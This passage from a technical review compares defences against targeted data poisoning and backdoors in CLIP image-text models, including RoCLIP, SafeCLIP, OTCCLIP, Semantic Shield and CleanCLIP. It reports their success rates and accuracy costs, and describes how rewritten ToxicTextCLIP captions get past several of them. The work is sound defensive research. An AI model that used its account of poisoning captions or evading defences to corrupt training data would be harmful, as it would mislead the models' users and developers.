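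The method depends on the photo's embedding still reflecting its real subject when the model selects a substitute caption. If the poison has already moved that embedding close to those of apple captions, the pool will supply more apple captions and strengthen the attack.

The spring model gives a rough estimate of how often the model must swap captions to resist the poisoning. Suppose the attacker plants 50 captions, and every copy of the photo gets a bicycle caption whenever the model uses the pool. With a swap every third epoch, the photo settles at about 48°, still just on the apple side of the 45° line. With a swap every second epoch, it settles at 35° and keeps its correct label.

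The experiments showed a similar difference. The researchers trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on a million pairs from CC3M for 24 epochs, and attacked 16 photos with 50 captions each. Without a defence, 15 of the 16 photos (93.75%) got the attacker's label. With a swap every third epoch, two did (12.5%), and with a swap every second epoch, none did. Even when the researchers raised the poisoning rate from 0.005% to 1%, swapping every second epoch kept the attack's success rate to 12.5%.

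Swapping captions lowers accuracy because clean images also lose their own captions. With a swap every third epoch, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third, although the paper calls RoCLIP's zero-shot performance "on-par" with CLIP's. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%, probably because of the random alterations rather than the pool. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the alterations alone raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 72.9%, and adding the pool lowered it to 67.1%.

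In the same small test, which used 15 poisoned pairs, the alterations alone cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5%, and adding the pool cut it to zero. A developer who wants some protection without losing accuracy could therefore start with the alterations, which many people already use to improve their models.

### Separating safe pairs from risky ones

Yang, He and colleagues proposed the similarity filter described in the previous section as a defence before training. They report that it greatly reduced the success of their attacks on image search and kept the model useful. A developer without a clean CLIP model might try to score the pairs with the model being trained. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested whether this would work.

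They scored the pairs after one epoch, when the difference between clean and poisoned pairs was largest. At a poisoning rate of 0.005%, a threshold that removed 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 15.7% of the clean ones. Removing 95% of the poison would have cost 38.1% of the clean pairs, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, nearly all of them. The researchers trained models on what remained after removing 75% and 85% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. (The paper gives both 58.3% and 53.84%. These would fit seven photos out of 12 and seven out of 13, but not the 16 photos of the main experiment.)

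Their objection to the filter, mentioned in the previous section, is based on this test. The test shows that one epoch of ordinary training is already too much, but it provides little evidence about a filter that uses a separate, clean model.

The same three researchers designed a second method, SafeCLIP, to sort the pairs before the model can learn the false ones. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman describe these steps:

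1. For five epochs, each encoder trains alone. The image encoder learns to give similar pictures similar embeddings, and the text encoder does the same for captions. Since no image meets its caption, the false pairs have no effect. The bicycle photo settles among other bicycles and the apple captions among other texts about apples.
2. The model trains once on all the pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss, but at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This roughly lines up the images with the texts.
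3. A mixture model divides the pairs by similarity. It treats the scores as a blend of two bell curves and calculates the probability that each pair belongs to the higher one. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 are "safe", and all others are "risky".
4. From then on, CLIP's ordinary loss applies only to the safe pairs. The images and captions of the risky pairs go on training separately. After each epoch, the method ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

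Without the second step, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, because the similarity scores were not very informative. When this step consisted of one slow pass, the share fell to 0.09%, but with two it was 6.8%.

Copies of the target photo look alike, so in the first step they could form a tight cluster of their own, away from other bicycles. To prevent this, SafeCLIP pairs each picture with its nearest neighbour from a random pool of pictures rather than with another version of itself. Without the nearest-neighbour pairing, the attack succeeded 12.5% of the time on the million image-caption pairs from CC3M and 25% on two smaller datasets.

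With the full method, none of the attacks succeeded in the main tests, which used 16 target photos, a ResNet-50 encoder and a poisoning rate of 0.05%:

| Training data | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million pairs from CC3M | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| CC3M | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| COCO, 80,000 pairs | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

A rate of 0.05% is 500 pairs in a million, though the paper does not make clear whether this covers one target photo or all 16.

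SafeCLIP's main advantage over RoCLIP is higher accuracy. On the full CC3M, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 19.4% without a defence, 18.2% with SafeCLIP and 5.8% with RoCLIP. Linear-probe accuracy was 33.2%, 34.3% and 21.8%, respectively. RoCLIP swapped captions every second epoch and trained for half as long.

SafeCLIP depends on the poisoned pairs being rare. When the researchers doubled the poisoning rate to 0.1%, one attack in 16 succeeded on the million pairs from CC3M. At 0.5%, the warm-up could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. Few attackers could reach that rate in a web-scale dataset, because they would have to plant millions of pairs.

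### Comparing regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare one embedding for the whole picture with one for the whole caption. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can hide a mismatch in the details. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares regions of the picture with individual words. It uses optimal transport, which distributes the weight of the regions among the words so that the total weighted distance is as small as possible. The distance between a region and a word is one minus their similarity.

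Take a photo with two regions, one showing a bicycle and the other a wall, and count only the main words of each caption. With invented costs:

| | "bicycle" | "wall" | "apples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle region | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| wall region | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each region sends out half of the goods, and each word in the caption must receive half. For "a bicycle by a wall", the best plan sends the bicycle region's half to "bicycle" and the wall region's half to "wall", for an average mismatch of (0.2 + 0.3)/2, or 0.25. For "apples by a wall", the best plan sends the bicycle region's half to "apples", and the average mismatch is (0.9 + 0.3)/2, or 0.6. If the plan could leave a word out, both halves would go to "wall" and the average mismatch would be only 0.5. Because every word must receive its share, the false word makes the caption fit less well.

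OTCCLIP calculates this cost between the photo and every caption in a pool of 10,000, then pairs the photo with the lowest-cost caption for training. It chooses each photo's caption independently, so several photos can get the same one. The method also adds terms to the loss that align image regions with words. Like RoCLIP, it assumes that the half-trained model can already recognise roughly what a picture shows.

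In the main tests, with a ResNet-50 encoder and 32 epochs of training, OTCCLIP cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 0% on a million pairs from CC3M, from 75% to 0% on Visual Genome and from 68.75% to 6.25% on COCO, although the paper's text gives 0% for all three. The poisoning rate is uncertain because the paper gives both 0.05% and 0.5%. When the researchers replaced optimal transport with CLIP's ordinary similarity and kept the rest of the method, 12.5% of the attacks succeeded.

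Zhang and colleagues also report higher accuracy than with any other method, including 10.5% zero-shot on ImageNet, compared with 9.6% for undefended CLIP. However, their figures for undefended CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in the 2023 RoCLIP paper, whose models trained for 24 epochs, so some of the improvement could come from longer training.

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) also compares image regions with words, but gets the words from a language model. For each caption or type of object, the language model lists 25 visible features, such as paws or sharp teeth for a dog, and the method keeps the five that best fit the picture. During training, the image encoder learns to attend less to regions that fit none of these features. Image-caption pairs whose picture fits the features poorly also count for less in the loss. For a caption about apples, the features might include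 a stem and shiny red skin, which a bicycle photo would match poorly.

They did not test an attack on a single photo. They paired many pictures of dogs with captions about boats and measured how often a poisoned picture brought up the attacker's captions in a search. The image encoder was a vision transformer that had already trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures:

| Training data | Poisoning rate | Attacker's captions in the first ten results, no defence | With Semantic Shield |
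|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.24% | 82.0% | 2.54% |
| Flickr30k | 0.065% | 82.23% | 2.54% |

The defense had little effect on ordinary searches. On COCO, the share of captions for which the matching picture appeared among the first ten results fell from 74.68% with the undefended poisoned model to 73.46% with the defended one.

This set-up favours the defence, because an encoder that has learned from labelled pictures can recognise a dog before it is trained on the false captions. CLIP trained from scratch would have to learn which image regions match which features from the poisoned data. Ishmam and Thomas also expect the method to work less well on charts and abstract texts, where a language model cannot list clear visible features.

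### Repairing a trained model

A developer who discovers the problem after training can try to undo the effect of the false pairs. As a second defence, Yang, He and colleagues train the poisoned model further on clean pairs, and again report that the attacks become much weaker with little harm to the model. But the clean dataset has to be about as large as the poisoned one. This is realistic if the poison entered while the developer was fine-tuning on a small dataset, but a developer who had 400 million clean pairs could train a new model on them instead of repairing the old one.

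*CleanCLIP* needs far less clean data, but it was designed for backdoors and tested only on them. The paper plants its "banana" backdoors in CLIP, then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs, using CLIP's loss plus a second loss that trains each encoder separately, much as in SafeCLIP's warm-up. With a patch as the trigger, fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.94% to 10.46% and lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 19.06% to 18.10%.

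Both losses are needed to weaken the backdoor and keep the model accurate. Fine-tuning with CLIP's ordinary loss alone left the backdoor working 99.8% of the time. The separate training alone reduced that to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 13.05% because the model lost some of its ability to match pictures with texts.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed here, unlike in Yang, He and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the attacks were of different kinds. Clean pairs about sheep and aeroplanes directly contradict an attack that links the two, but the trigger patch never appears in clean pairs, so fine-tuning on them does little to remove its effect. A poisoned bicycle photo should fall between these cases, since the clean data contains other bicycles but not that photo.

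*CleanCLIP* also tested the method on OpenAI's CLIP. Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, planted the backdoor. Repair with 250,000 clean pairs then cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. This model is much closer to what people use, but its backdoor came from a short round of fine-tuning and might be easier to remove than one learned while training from scratch.

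Developers who only need a classifier can fine-tune the image encoder on labelled pictures. With 50,000 ImageNet pictures, this reduced the success rates of all four backdoors in the main test to between 0% and 0.17%. Carlini and Terzis's linear probes used the same amount of labelled data and remained vulnerable to targeted attacks. However, a probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so fine-tuning the encoder might still undo targeted poisoning. The paper does not test this.

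The other methods also have results for backdoors, all with a visible patch as the trigger in this table:

| Defence | Training data and poison | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs from CC3M, 150 poisoned | 78% | 0% |
| SafeCLIP | CC3M, 0.05% poisoned | 100% | 0% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million pairs from CC3M, 0.5% poisoned | 93.25% | 0% |
| *CleanCLIP* | CC3M, 1,500 poisoned | 99.94% | 10.46% |
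| Semantic Shield | COCO, 0.01% poisoned | 90.66% | 0.9% |

Semantic Shield's figures are for the top search result, while the others are for classification. CleanCLIP has the weakest result, but it is the only one of the five that works on a finished model without retraining it.

Newer work still concentrates on backdoors. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) fine-tunes a poisoned model to remove a trigger that stands for "umbrella". *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) is also about backdoors, as its title indicates.

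### Results against better captions

The attacks in these tests mostly used captions as the researchers found them. *ToxicTextCLIP*, which selects and rewrites captions so that their background fits the target word, tested its captions against three of the defences. It used the same set-up as in its other tests, with 24 target photos. The table shows how many photos got the attacker's label. "Ordinary" captions were chosen by Yang, He and colleagues' method, without ranking or rewriting.

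| Defence | CC3M, ordinary | CC3M, *ToxicTextCLIP* | YFCC15M, ordinary | YFCC15M, *ToxicTextCLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.50% | 95.83% | 66.67% | 91.67% |
| RoCLIP | 33.33% | 70.83% | 50.00% | 75.00% |
| *CleanCLIP* | 45.83% | 75.00% | 58.33% | 83.33% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.00% | 64.17% | 16.67% | 54.17% |

The 64.17% figure cannot come from a single run on 24 photos, because it would equal 15.4 photos. It could be an average over five runs (77 of 120) or a misprint for 54.17% (13 of 24).

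With the better captions, the attack succeeded more than half the time under every defence. This is partly because the attack was stronger before any defence was applied. The defences mostly saved about as many photos as they had with the ordinary captions. On CC3M, RoCLIP saved six photos instead of seven, and CleanCLIP saved five instead of four. On YFCC15M, each of these two defences saved the same number with both kinds of caption. Only SafeCLIP on YFCC15M clearly saved fewer photos, nine instead of 12.

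A method that looks for mismatched pairs doesn't do better against captions with fitting backgrounds, even though they should look more suspicious at first. A caption entirely about apples has even less in common with a bicycle photo than one that also mentions a street. The reason is probably that, once some of the poison gets through, captions with fitting backgrounds pull the photo more directly towards real texts about apples, so they need fewer training steps to get it there.

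The defence can then help the attacker. When RoCLIP searches its pool for the caption nearest to the photo, it may find a genuine caption about apples. The similarity scores of the false pairs also rise together, which could move those pairs into SafeCLIP's safe set. This is an inference, because *ToxicTextCLIP* reports only how often the attacks succeeded, not which pairs the defences missed.

The explanation must be different for repair after training, because *CleanCLIP* does not look for mismatched pairs. The photo may have moved further towards the apple texts, so the same amount of clean training no longer brings it back. After the repair, the attack succeeded on 14 photos with only selection, 13 with only rewriting and 18 with both.

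*CleanCLIP* also did little against the paper's text backdoor on CC3M, where a rare letter combination in a caption brings up photos of boats. A boat photo ranked first for 92.66% of captions without a defence and for 90.66% after *CleanCLIP*'s repair. RoCLIP reduced this to 48.21% and SafeCLIP to 29.72%.

*ToxicTextCLIP* suggests that future defences should check whether the things a caption mentions are visible in the picture. OTCCLIP and Semantic Shield already do something similar, but neither was in this test.

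### Different results for the same defence

The nearest thing to an independent comparison comes from researchers who reran RoCLIP and SafeCLIP to test their own methods. All of the following results are for targeted attacks on about a million pairs from CC3M, without *ToxicTextCLIP*'s improved captions:

| Defence | Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | Zhang and colleagues | *ToxicTextCLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|
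| none | 93.75% | 93.75% | 62.50% |
| RoCLIP | 0% to 12.5% | 56.25% | 33.33% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 6.25% | 25.00% |

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both performed worse when other people tested them than in their designers' own tests. SafeCLIP protected better than RoCLIP across the reruns, but the results give no reason to expect complete protection from either.

Different settings probably explain some of the gap. If Zhang and colleagues really used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, they tested SafeCLIP at a rate where its designers had already found it struggles. *ToxicTextCLIP* trained the defended models for ten epochs, whereas the defences' designers used 24 for RoCLIP and 48 for SafeCLIP. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the defended models, which would have helped show whether the defences were working as intended. Researchers presenting a new attack or defence also have little incentive to tune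 an older defence carefully.

The papers also disagree about how long SafeCLIP takes to train. SafeCLIP's designers estimate that it adds about 30% to the total training time, and that one of its epochs takes about as long as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues measured 4 hours 11 minutes per epoch for SafeCLIP, 2 hours 7 minutes for OTCCLIP and 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP. They say SafeCLIP is slow because it trains on both original and altered versions of the risky pairs, which nearly doubles the amount of data.

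For targeted poisoning, all of this evidence comes from small datasets. SafeCLIP's largest test used the three million pairs of CC3M, and the largest tests in the RoCLIP and OTCCLIP papers used one million. Undefended models trained on a million pairs from CC3M classified only about 10% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's model with the same type of image encoder. A model trained on more data should recognise a bicycle more reliably, which would help methods that depend on detecting mismatches between pictures and captions. But each epoch would also contain far more data, so the model may learn the false pairs before a defence that acts only between epochs can remove them.

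The tests also used much higher poisoning rates than a realistic attack would. The lowest rate for one photo was 0.0035%, or 35 pairs in a million, which is 14 times the rate in the LAION-400M experiment. SafeCLIP should do better at lower rates, since it has trouble only when poisoned pairs are common. If its warm-up let through the same 0.09% of poisoned pairs on LAION-400M, about one of an attacker's 1,000 pairs would be in the safe set at the start. Only a much larger experiment could show whether the other 999 would stay out as the safe set grew.
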